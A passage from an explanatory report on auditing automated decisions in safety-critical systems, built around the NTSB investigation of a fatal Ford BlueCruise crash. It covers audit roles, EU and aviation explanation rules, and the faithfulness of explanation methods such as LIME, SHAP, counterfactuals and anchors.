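# Auditing algorithmic decisions in safety-critical systems: what explanations can show and what an audit requires

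## What are an audit and an explanation?

Algorithmic auditing means checking automated decision systems, and the organisations that build or operate them, against stated criteria. An automated decision system is software that makes or proposes a decision, together with the people, sensors and procedures around it. The name comes from financial auditing, and the best-known cases concern whether a program that scores defendants, job applicants or welfare claimants treats some groups worse than others. Cars, aircraft, hospitals and power grids now depend on similar software. These are safety-critical systems, meaning that a failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. When one goes wrong, people outside the company often ask for an explanation, which is a statement of why the system gave a certain output or how it behaves in general. People disagree about how useful such explanations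 are to an auditor.

### A car that did not brake

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into another stopped car. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford was in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Neither the driver nor the car braked. These details come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on this crash and a similar one in San Antonio, Texas, eight days earlier.

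An outsider would have several questions. Did the car detect the stopped vehicle? If so, why did it not brake, and was that a fault or a design decision? Was the driver watching the road, and how did the car's own monitoring classify the driver's attention? Would the car have stopped from 45 mph, the posted limit in that work zone? Would any other Mach-E with the same software do the same? Should Ford have sold the car that way?

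The NTSB could answer several of these questions in detail. Two seconds before impact, the combined radar and camera signal showed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and off to the right. It then showed no vehicle for about a second and, with 0.4 seconds left, a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead. The software's confidence in the detection stayed at 0 on a scale that runs to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5. Cruise control, a separate function, would not have helped either, because Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford did this because the sensors too easily mistake signs and overpasses for stopped cars at long range, and braking for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The driver monitor, a camera that tracks gaze, rated the driver attentive with high confidence. Its one still image shows her holding a dark object, and the NTSB concluded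 that she had probably been using her phone.

Whether Ford should have sold the car that way is a different kind of question. No one can answer it from sensor logs alone, because the answer also depends on the standard the car is measured against.

### The parts of an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set in advance. This definition gives an audit six parts: an auditor, who checks; an audited party, whose system it is; the object under examination; a criterion the object has to satisfy; evidence; and a consequence, which is whatever follows from the verdict.

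An audit of Ford's BlueCruise could examine the emergency-braking software, the whole car with its driver monitor, or the process by which Ford settled on 65 mph. Verma and colleagues distinguish a narrow conception of auditing, which tests a system's outputs for different inputs, from a broad one, which examines how the organisation governs its development work. Some researchers use the word only for the narrow kind. Danaë Metaxa, a computer scientist interviewed in Scheffler's *Opening AI's black box* (2026), describes an audit as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals. By that definition, the NTSB was not conducting an audit when it took the recording modules out of the wrecked cars. The broader sense is the useful one for safety.

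BlueCruise also shows how a missing criterion limits an audit. When Ford built these cars, there were no minimum federal safety standards for the driver-assistance features involved, so an auditor in 2022 could have compared the car with little besides Ford's own claims. Even the owner's manual, which warned of various limits, did not mention the 65 mph rule. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires criteria to be standardised, public, and precise enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. A criterion such as "detects a stationary car at night and brakes from a stated speed" could meet these requirements, but "safe enough" does not. A newer federal standard does cover situations like the two crashes.

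Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information, which regulators, courts or citizens' groups then have to understand and act on, so audits do not ensure accountability. The aftermath of the crashes fits his description. The NTSB issued six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, the road-safety regulator NHTSA and Ford. It also repeated an older recommendation that new cars detect drunk drivers, a subject on which NHTSA had already missed a statutory deadline.

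Testing, evaluation and certification overlap with auditing. Testing produces evidence, for example by driving a car at a dummy target and measuring whether it stops. A test becomes part of an audit when an auditor judges the result against a criterion and is accountable for that judgment. Much of the published work described as auditing does not include this step. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, looks for an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard and evaluation of the system as a whole. Over half of the documents it covers specify no auditor role, and it concludes that they resemble evaluations more than formal audits. Certification is a decision that can follow an audit, and *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) places it at the end of the auditing stage, before deployment.

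Unlike an audit, an accident investigation starts from one event and looks for its causes, whether or not any criterion covers them. For example, the NTSB faulted Ford for letting drivers set a cruise speed up to 20 mph over the limit, although it found no federal guidance in that field. The two can overlap, though. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an audit retrospective when it evaluates past behaviour and prospective when it comes before deployment or covers situations that have not yet arisen. An investigation of one crash can supply much of the evidence for a retrospective audit.

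### Who the auditor is

An internal auditor works for the audited party. A contracted auditor belongs to an outside firm that the audited party hires. An independent auditor has neither tie and may be a regulator, an accident board, a university group or a journalist. The literature has no settled terms for these roles, so the phrase "external audit" doesn't by itself show who paid for the audit. Cen and Alur call contracted auditors "external" and independent ones "third-party", while *AI auditing* (2024) classes anyone under contract to the audited party as internal, including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire.

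Each kind of auditor has drawbacks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compares auditors by independence, resources, competence and access. Internal auditors know the product and have full access, but they serve private interests. Auditors selected by the audited party have specialist skill, but they also have a motive to be lenient because they want to be selected again. Public bodies work under public scrutiny and can hold legal mandates, but their budgets are slow to adjust. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) is more critical of contracted auditors. If the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and little can happen as a result of the audit, the audit may function no differently from the company checking itself.

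An independent auditor can still depend on the audited party for evidence. The NTSB chose its own questions and reached its own conclusions about the Mach-E, but Ford retrieved and decrypted the driver-monitoring data from San Antonio, working with the monitor's vendor and using a tool that is not on the market.

### Auditability

Verma and colleagues use "auditability" to mean the system's design features and the technical and organisational processes that make an audit possible. They include the availability, accessibility and traceability of data, decisions and processes. For systems that act on their own, *Auditable Agents* (2026) divides auditability into the ability to reconstruct what a system did, to check whether it complied with policy, and to attribute responsibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that authorised parties should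 be able to reconstruct and verify decisions both while the system is running and afterwards.

The two Fords show why this has to be built in. Both ran the same version of the software, and in Philadelphia the BlueCruise module stored the detections and confidence values described above. But the same type of module in the San Antonio car stored nothing about the crash, perhaps because the impact cut its power, as Ford suggested, so nobody knows what the car's sensors registered before it hit a stopped Honda. By design, none of the car's recorders keeps the speed limit the car detected, or whether the version of cruise control that follows speed limits was on.

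Auditability is also distinct from explainability, which Verma and colleagues describe as making a system's technical and decision-making processes visible and understandable to people. By their definition, a system can be auditable whether or not it is explainable. But in the same chapter they call explainability a critical contributor to effective auditability, and they count the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing.

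### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations can be classified by what they cover and where they come from. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the failure to brake at 3:16 a.m. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, such as how it treats stationary objects at different speeds. Some models are readable by design, so their own rules or weights can serve as the explanation. If people cannot read the model, a separate method has to produce a post-hoc explanation, which is one made after the decision.

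Explanations also come in different forms. Three are common enough to need names, and each fits into an everyday sentence:

- A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one output. "The car kept going mostly because it was dark, and partly because it was travelling fast."
- A counterfactual explanation names the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. "At 55 mph instead of 72, the car would have braked."
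- A rule states a condition and what follows from it. "Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle."

The rule is real, but the attribution and the counterfactual are invented, and nobody has shown that either is true of the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB offered something close to a counterfactual when it found that at 45 mph the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or soften the collision. A strict counterfactual explanation states what the model would have computed. The NTSB gave only a likelihood, based on how the Mach-E performs in existing tests, and did not analyze how the software makes decisions.

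Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A rule that engineers wrote into the software is faithful as long as the car runs that software. A post-hoc explanation can read just as well and be wrong, depending on the algorithm that generates it. Even a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that the decision was sound. "The monitor gave no warning because it rated the driver attentive" is a faithful account of what happened in Philadelphia, but the rating was probably mistaken.

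### Levels of access

What an auditor can verify depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internals, such as its parameters and source code. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, documents and the staff who made the decisions. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to a model's parameters to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They hold that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, but how much more an auditor needs is disputed. They also describe intermediate levels, such as access to the probabilities a model computes before it produces an output. The confidence value of 0 in the Philadelphia record is roughly the kind of evidence that level of access provides.

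One investigation can draw on several levels. In a black-box test, the NTSB had a test driver hold a phone upright in front of the monitoring camera to see how the system would classify the driver's gaze. The NTSB learned the reason for the 65 mph rule by talking with Ford's representatives, and testing could not have revealed it. Outsiders without standing get far less information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, but Tesla had redacted the reasons.

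### What safety adds

The vocabulary introduced so far carries over fairly well from fairness audits to safety-critical systems, but some of the methods do not, mainly because failures in these systems are rare. Cen and Alur's running example is a New York City law under which an auditor of hiring software computes selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor normally uses historical data and needs enough of it for statistical significance. A busy employer has thousands of past decisions. Ford reported 35 incidents involving its partial automation to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal, and the NTSB doubts that the national database that collects these reports is complete. Three fatal crashes on different roads are too few to support much statistical analysis. Test cases are also harder to submit, because the input is a driving situation, such as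 a dark highway at 72 mph, rather than a form.

The harm also cannot be undone. Verma and colleagues recount that the Dutch government announced a €61 million compensation plan, with refunds for more than 10,000 students, after external audits found that the student-finance agency's checks on grants had indirectly discriminated. Compensation cannot undo a fatal crash, so auditors of a safety-critical system have to do most of their work beforehand, examining failures that may never have happened yet. Diakopoulos likewise considers pre-deployment audits particularly necessary for high-risk or rare scenarios.

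It can also be unclear what "the decision" was. In the Philadelphia crash, it was spread over radar and camera, the software that combined their signals, the threshold for emergency braking, the cruise-control rule, the driver monitor, and a driver who was impaired by alcohol and had let the car run 27 mph over the limit. A faithful explanation of any one of these would leave most of the crash unexplained. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and listed Ford's poor integration of speed management with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. Sometimes it is unclear whether the software was controlling the car. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver told police that the self-driving feature had been on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's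 self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

One view is that explanations are enough for an audit, because an auditor who has a true account of why a system decides as it does can compare those reasons with the criterion and needs little more. The 65 mph rule makes this somewhat plausible, since anyone who reads it can start to judge the design without testing a car. The opposing view is that explanations are unnecessary, because tests, records and documents can be enough. An auditor who drives a Mach-E at a stationary target at night, at 72 mph, will find out whether it brakes and may not need to know why.

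## What must an explanation show to serve an audit?

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on who receives it. A customer who can't get a phone contract because of a credit score needs reasons she can contest, such as a wrong address or a factor that ought not to count. An auditor has to reach a finding that other people will rely on, so the auditor needs evidence that is reproducible, that a third party can check, and that belongs to a known version of the software. EU data-protection law has fairly developed rules on what a company owes the person affected. Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on what an auditor needs.

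### Reasons a person can contest

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In 2019 an Austrian court held that the firm had not told her enough. The firm disclosed nothing further, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

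According to the Vienna court, the information the firm gave CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. If that is right, the firm explained a different result from the one that led to her being refused the contract. The court worried that without a way to check explanations, any company could give an incorrect one.

It had also appointed an expert, who said CK would need the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. With that material someone could recompute her score and compare it with other people's, which is roughly what an auditor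 would want to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt the list. It held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, could be enough. The right is meant to let her express her point of view and contest the decision, and a formula she can't understand doesn't help her do that.

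The words "actually applied" amount to a legal demand for faithfulness, meaning that the firm must explain how the real result came about. A separate part of the same article lets CK check that her own data are correct, but the judgment gives her no general means of checking that the explanation matches the computation. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. This is closer to an audit, since an official body gets evidence that she does not. But the judges gave that body the task of balancing interests, and they did not directly answer the Vienna court's question about whether it should also verify the explanation.

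In safety-critical systems too, the explanation has to describe what the system actually did, and the company can confidentially disclose evidence that it won't publish. But contesting the decision works less well as a remedy, because a successful challenge can still get CK a phone contract but can't undo a crash caused by a failure to brake.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, has three articles that relate to explanation, and they serve different people.

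*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system after sale and notice substantial modifications. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, it leaves open whether the log must be detailed enough to reconstruct a single decision.

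Article 13 concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must make its operation transparent enough for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering such things as accuracy and known risks. The instructions must cover the system's capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable", so a system with no such capabilities can comply.

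Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation. According to *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on output from the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the person considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the right matters only where the GDPR does not already give a right to an explanation. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 is mainly useful where a human made the decision with the software's help.

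Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The article doesn't give a reason. Security may be one, since an account of how a power grid is protected could help an attacker.

Cars and aircraft fall outside all three articles for a different reason. They are listed in Section B of Annex I, which covers products that already have their own approval regimes, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes vehicle and aviation rules. Those requirements include Articles 12 and 13 but not Article 86.

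An amending regulation signed on July 8, 2026 (full text on EUR-Lex) also postponed the main high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The duties won't apply to a model already on the market by the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. Article 86 was not postponed, so on its wording it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

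| System | Logs and instructions (Articles 12 and 13) | Explanation to the person affected (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking in a car | Only through vehicle rules | No |
| Machine learning in an aircraft | Only through aviation rules | No |
| Safety component of a power grid | From December 2, 2027 | No, expressly excluded |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | From August 2, 2028 | Only if its use is also in Annex III |
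| Software for triaging emergency patients | From December 2, 2027 | Yes |

The gaps in the last column matter less to an auditor than they seem to. A plain-language account of "the main elements of the decision" gives the auditor something to investigate, but the logs and technical documents would be more useful.

### Who must explain and who holds the evidence

The duty in Article 86 falls on the deployer, for example the hospital that runs the triage software. The hospital can say which symptoms a nurse entered and that the nurse followed the software's ranking. It usually can't say why the model ranks one symptom above another. The provider has the training data, test results and design documents, and Article 13 obliges it to pass on instructions for use, which contain much less information. The fuller technical documentation is meant for public authorities and the bodies that assess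 conformity.

The provider may not have everything either, because it may have bought the model from someone else. The July 2026 amendments partly address this. In the version on EUR-Lex, a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The agreement does not extend to the hospital or the patient.

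In CK's case, the phone operator refused the contract but the scoring firm knew the formula, and the courts dealt with this by putting the duty to explain on the scoring firm. With the San Antonio Mach-E, Ford itself needed its supplier's help to access the driver-monitoring data. An auditor who questions only the party with the legal duty to explain may get a sincere answer from someone who has never seen the evidence. It therefore makes sense to ask early which organisation holds which evidence, and whether the auditor's powers or contract cover that organisation.

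### What a certifying authority asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and writes much of Europe's aviation safety guidance. In March 2024 it published Issue 2 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence (EASA, 2024), which guides applicants, the companies seeking approval for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The paper covers explanations for pilots and other end users separately. Its chapter on "development & post-ops" explainability covers explanations for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, whose needs are close to an auditor's. The chapter sets applicants four objectives that bear directly on what an explanation should do for these readers.

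Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than end users who will need explanations at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. If Ford had followed EXP-01, then before selling the car it would have had to name crash investigators as people who would need explanations and decide what expertise to expect of them.

Under EXP-02, the applicant describes what each of these groups needs. EASA expects the explanations to help with at least three goals, which are strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting bias that remains in the trained model, and showing that the system has no unintended behaviours. The last is the hardest because it covers every situation the system could encounter. Explanations of single decisions can reveal an unintended behaviour, but they can't show that there are none.

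EXP-03 calls for the applicant to identify and document the methods that meet those needs, at "item" level, at output level, or both. An item-level, or global, explanation covers the machine-learning component as a whole. For an image-recognition network, one method is to find the pictures that most strongly activate parts of the network. An output-level explanation covers one result. One example is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. EASA wants the applicant to be clear about which kind it is offering. It intends item-level explanations for people involved in development and post-operational work, while output-level ones can be simpler and may suit everyone, including end users. An auditor needs both, because a saliency map for one landing doesn't show how the system treats landings in general, and a general description doesn't establish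 what happened on a particular landing.

EXP-04 shifts the subject from methods to design. The system must be able to indicate how confident it is in its output, based on actual measurements or a quantified level of uncertainty. The Mach-E's detection confidence was similar to this. Such a number is useful to an auditor only if someone has established what it measures. A 0 could mean that the software detected nothing, or that it detected something but assigned it no confidence, and these would indicate different faults. The rest of the chapter, on monitoring and recording, depends partly on this confidence value.

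None of the four objectives sets a figure for how closely an explanation must match the model. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects best practice to emerge from research. An applicant could therefore formally satisfy EXP-03 with a well-documented method whose explanations do not match the model very closely.

The paper puts a condition before all the objectives that protects against this, at least in part. The condition is "learning assurance", EASA's name for the work of showing that a trained system performs its intended function, at a stated level of performance, within its operating domain (the conditions it is designed and approved for). EASA considers explainability "impractical" without the confidence that this work provides. Suppose a saliency map indicates that a network used a runway's edges to locate it. That is reassuring if tests have already established that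 the network finds runways reliably in rain, at dusk and at unfamiliar airports. Without that evidence, the map shows only that the network used a sensible part of the image in one case.

This is somewhat circular, because the paper also calls for explanations to support learning assurance, for example by exposing bias. It acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner workings of a complex neural network transparent enough. I think the two claims are consistent if favourable and unfavourable explanations count differently.

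A saliency map that highlights the sky instead of the runway is a reason to doubt the system at any stage, but one that highlights the runway adds confidence only after the testing is done.

All of this is guidance, and binding rules are still some way off. In November 2025, EASA published a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness written in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, in the aviation-training press, quotes the agency as planning a second proposal to connect these specifications to existing aviation rules. EASA (2026) has also opened a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until August 12, 2026. It extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human end user may be remote or absent. If nobody is there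 to read an explanation during the flight, more would depend on the explanations that investigators and certifiers can get afterwards.

The industry standard that should supply the engineering detail, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is late. In August 2025, its drafting committee was aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

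### The reasons behind the model

Even a faithful explanation of a well-tested model leaves out why people built it that way. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, argue that explanation methods describe a model without justifying it. A method might report that a model gives a feature a large weight. The feature has that weight because it helped produce accurate results in training, but people chose the training data and decided which errors mattered most. Anyone judging whether the weight is a good one has to examine those decisions and consult the people answerable for them.

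For example, the developer of a self-driving car might accept many false alarms about pedestrians to miss fewer real ones. Ford made the opposite trade with its 65 mph rule for cruise control, accepting missed vehicles to avoid false alarms. An attribution computed from a single camera frame could not have shown why Ford chose that rule.

McDermid and colleagues also distinguish between the people who ask for explanations. Someone who wants to challenge a prediction needs a local explanation after the event, as CK did. A regulator checking compliance may get more from a global explanation that helps to show whether the system is fit for its purpose. They list accident investigators, such as the NTSB, as a separate group. They based this classification on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical work to confirm it, so it is best treated as provisional.

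An auditor can do without the developer's reasons when the criterion is about behaviour, such as whether the car brakes, and tests can cover the relevant situations. The case for ignoring those reasons is weaker for rare situations, because an auditor can't stage every arrangement of stopped cars, darkness and roadworks. Design documents can show which of these the engineers considered and which they knowingly left unhandled. A dated document from before the release is much better evidence than an interview, because people can invent good reasons after a crash.

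Safety engineers have an established method for combining these materials, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, for example that a car in hands-free mode will not hit a stationary vehicle at any speed the mode allows. Engineers divide this into smaller claims: the sensors detect the vehicle in time, the software treats the detection as real, the brakes respond, and an attentive driver intervenes if any of these fails. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as track tests, detection statistics or studies of how quickly drivers take over.

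Explanations usually belong at the lower levels of such an argument. A feature attribution might support the claim that the detector responds to a vehicle's shape and not just its lights, which matters when the stopped car is dark, but it can't establish the top-level claim. Writing the argument can also reveal gaps without any explanation method. Anyone writing this case for the Mach-E would have had to record the 65 mph rule and show that emergency braking or the driver would compensate for it.

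The weakness of a safety case is that the audited party normally writes it and selects the evidence. An auditor should therefore spend less time judging how well the argument reads and more time looking for a situation in which one of its smaller claims is false.

### A checklist for one braking decision

The Philadelphia crash is a useful test case because its record is unusually good. One explanation of the crash is, "The car did not brake because its confidence in the detection stayed at 0, and emergency braking requires a 5." To serve as audit evidence, this explanation should satisfy eight requirements.

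1. It states what it explains. This one covers a single output of the emergency-braking function. It leaves out cruise control, the driver monitor and the driver.
2. It bears on a stated criterion. Without a federal standard to apply, an auditor would have to adopt a criterion openly, such as "brakes for a stationary car at night from 72 mph".
3. It belongs to an identified software version. Both crashed Fords ran the same one, which makes the Philadelphia finding relevant to San Antonio. It may not hold for a car with a later update.
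4. It rests on data stored at the time. The Philadelphia car meets this requirement. The same sentence about the San Antonio car, whose module stored nothing, would be a guess.
5. Someone other than the audited party can check it. Investigators can compare the sentence with the stored values. Ford's reason for the 65 mph rule is harder to check, because it came from Ford's representatives, and an auditor would want the design documents too.
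6. It survives repetition. If an engineer feeds the same sensor signals into the same software, the confidence should again stay at 0. The NTSB's investigation left this open.
7. It makes predictions that could fail. "Confidence was 0" makes hardly any, because it doesn't explain why the confidence was 0. "Confidence was 0 because the road was dark" would predict better results in daylight, and a test track could prove it wrong.
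8. It leads back to a human decision and the reasons for it. Someone set the threshold at 5. The auditor needs to know who did, what tests they relied on, and how they weighed missed vehicles against false alarms.

An auditor needs more of these for some conclusions than for others. The stored values are enough to establish that emergency braking never reached its threshold in Philadelphia. To conclude that any other Mach-E with the same software would do the same, the auditor also needs the repeated runs and the tested predictions. To judge whether Ford should have sold the car that way, the auditor needs a criterion and Ford's reasons at the time.

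## How are explanations of single decisions computed, and how faithful are they?

Anyone who knows Ford's 65 mph rule can say why cruise control did not slow the car at 72 mph. A trained neural network contains no written rule like that, so engineers use separate methods to explain its decisions. Five common kinds are LIME, saliency maps, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. Applying all five to a known rule shows how much their explanations can differ.

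Let m be 1 if cruise control slows for a stationary vehicle and 0 if it does not. In this simplified version of the rule, which is not Ford's code, m is 1 up to 65 mph and 0 above that. Assume the software also receives a darkness reading but ignores it. The decision to explain is m = 0 at 72 mph in the dark.

### Five methods on one rule

LIME fits a simple model around one input. It generates random variations n of the input x, runs the real model on each, and looks for the weights w that best predict the outputs from the changes in the inputs. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, express this as minimising

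Σ ( m(n) − m(x) − w · (n − x) )²

summed over the variations. The weights are the explanation.

The weight given to speed depends on how far the variations spread, which someone has to choose. With a standard deviation of 2 mph, nearly all of them stay above the 65 mph threshold, and the weight is about −0.0004 per mph. With a standard deviation of 10 mph, about a quarter fall below it, and the weight is about −0.03 per mph. Both weights are correct for their neighbourhoods, but −0.0004 suggests that speed hardly mattered.

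As the spread shrinks towards zero, the LIME weights turn into the gradient, ∂m/∂x, which measures how fast the output changes with each input. An image has a gradient value for every pixel, and a heat map of these values is a saliency map. For the speed rule at 72 mph the gradient is exactly 0, since a car at 72.1 mph gets the same treatment. Neural networks can have flat regions like this too. Integrated gradients, one of the variants that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe, gets around them by adding up the gradients on a straight line from a baseline input b to x:

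(x − b) × ∫₀¹ ∂m(b + α(x − b))/∂x dα

The result depends on the baseline. If we smooth the rule slightly so that it has a gradient everywhere, speed gets a score of −1 with a baseline of 0 mph and about 0 with a baseline of 70 mph. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the input.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated to earn it. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this output and the average output. Let g(T) be the expected output when only the inputs in the set T are known. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

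φᵢ = Σ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! × ( g(T ∪ {i}) − g(T) )

summed over every set T that leaves out i. In words, it is the average change in the expected output when input i becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. If the baseline is everyday driving, with 80% of it at 65 mph or less, the average output is 0.8 and speed gets a value of −0.8. If the baseline is motorway traffic at night, with only 30% at 65 mph or less, speed gets −0.3. (Darkness gets 0 in both cases, provided it is unrelated to speed.) The number of sets doubles with every added input, so in practice the software samples them.

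A counterfactual explanation is the input x′ that minimises a distance d(x, x′) while m(x′) differs from m(x). For the speed rule, it is 65 mph. When there are several inputs, someone has to decide how to weight them in the distance, for example how many miles per hour count as much as an hour of daylight. Counterfactuals are useful to auditors because anyone who can run the model can check that x′ changes the decision, but it is harder to show that no closer input would do so.

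An anchor is a set of conditions A that the input meets and under which the output nearly always stays the same:

P( m(z) = m(x) given that z meets A ) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly generated input and τ is a chosen level such as 0.95. The algorithm adds conditions one at a time, estimates this probability by sampling, and prefers anchors that cover many inputs. "Speed above 65 mph" is a perfect anchor for the decision at 72 mph. In general the guarantee is statistical, not logical, and at τ = 0.95 up to one input in twenty may behave differently. For a safety-critical system, those could be the inputs that matter.

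The counterfactual and the anchor recover Ford's threshold, while the three kinds of attribution do not. The first two succeed partly because a threshold on a single input is easy to express in either form. For a camera image with a million pixels, the nearest counterfactual may be a change too small for anyone to see, and an anchor may need so many conditions that it covers few images besides the original.

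### When one input copies another

Computing Shapley values requires a rule for handling unknown inputs, and two reasonable rules can give different answers. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show this with a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model m takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. The first input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is always a copy of it. The decision to explain is the output 1 for the input (1, 1).

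One option is to ignore the correlation and draw the unknown input from its overall distribution, whatever the value of the known input. The other is to keep the correlation, so that knowing x₂ = 1 also means knowing x₁ = 1. The expected outputs are as follows.

| Known inputs | Correlation broken | Correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
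| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two possible orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes. With the correlation broken, x₁ raises the expected output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ never changes it, so their values are 0.5 and 0. With the correlation respected, whichever input comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25.

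Both calculations are correct by their own definitions, but someone who asks "does the model use x₂?" gets "no" from one and apparently "yes" from the other. Janzing and colleagues favour breaking the correlation. They argue that the inputs cause an algorithm's output, however the features are related in the world, and that changing x₂ by hand would not change this output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dispute over whether to break the correlation. Some researchers want a method to register indirect influence, which helps if a lender's model ignores race but uses a postcode that stands in for it. Each choice also has a drawback. Respecting the correlation requires a further model of how the inputs relate to each other, and breaking it means running the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0).

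In a car, that second drawback can be an advantage. Suppose x₁ is the reading of the main speed sensor and x₂ that of a backup, and an auditor wants to know whether the backup takes over when the main sensor fails. The value 0 correctly suggests that it doesn't, whereas 0.25 wrongly suggests that it does. The input (1, 0) may be an artefact of the method for a lender, but in a car it represents a sensor fault, and an auditor should want to know how the model responds to it.

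Versions of SHAP differ in how they treat correlations between input features. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define SHAP so that it respects these correlations. According to Janzing and colleagues, the original 2017 proposal did too, but its approximation broke them, and one component of the SHAP software later switched to breaking them outright. An auditor who receives SHAP values as evidence should ask which version and baseline were used.

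### What counts as faithful

Anyone can compare an explanation of the speed rule with the rule itself, but a large network has no such reference, so researchers compare explanations with how the model behaves when its inputs change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines three such measures, among others. Let s be the model's score for the output being explained.

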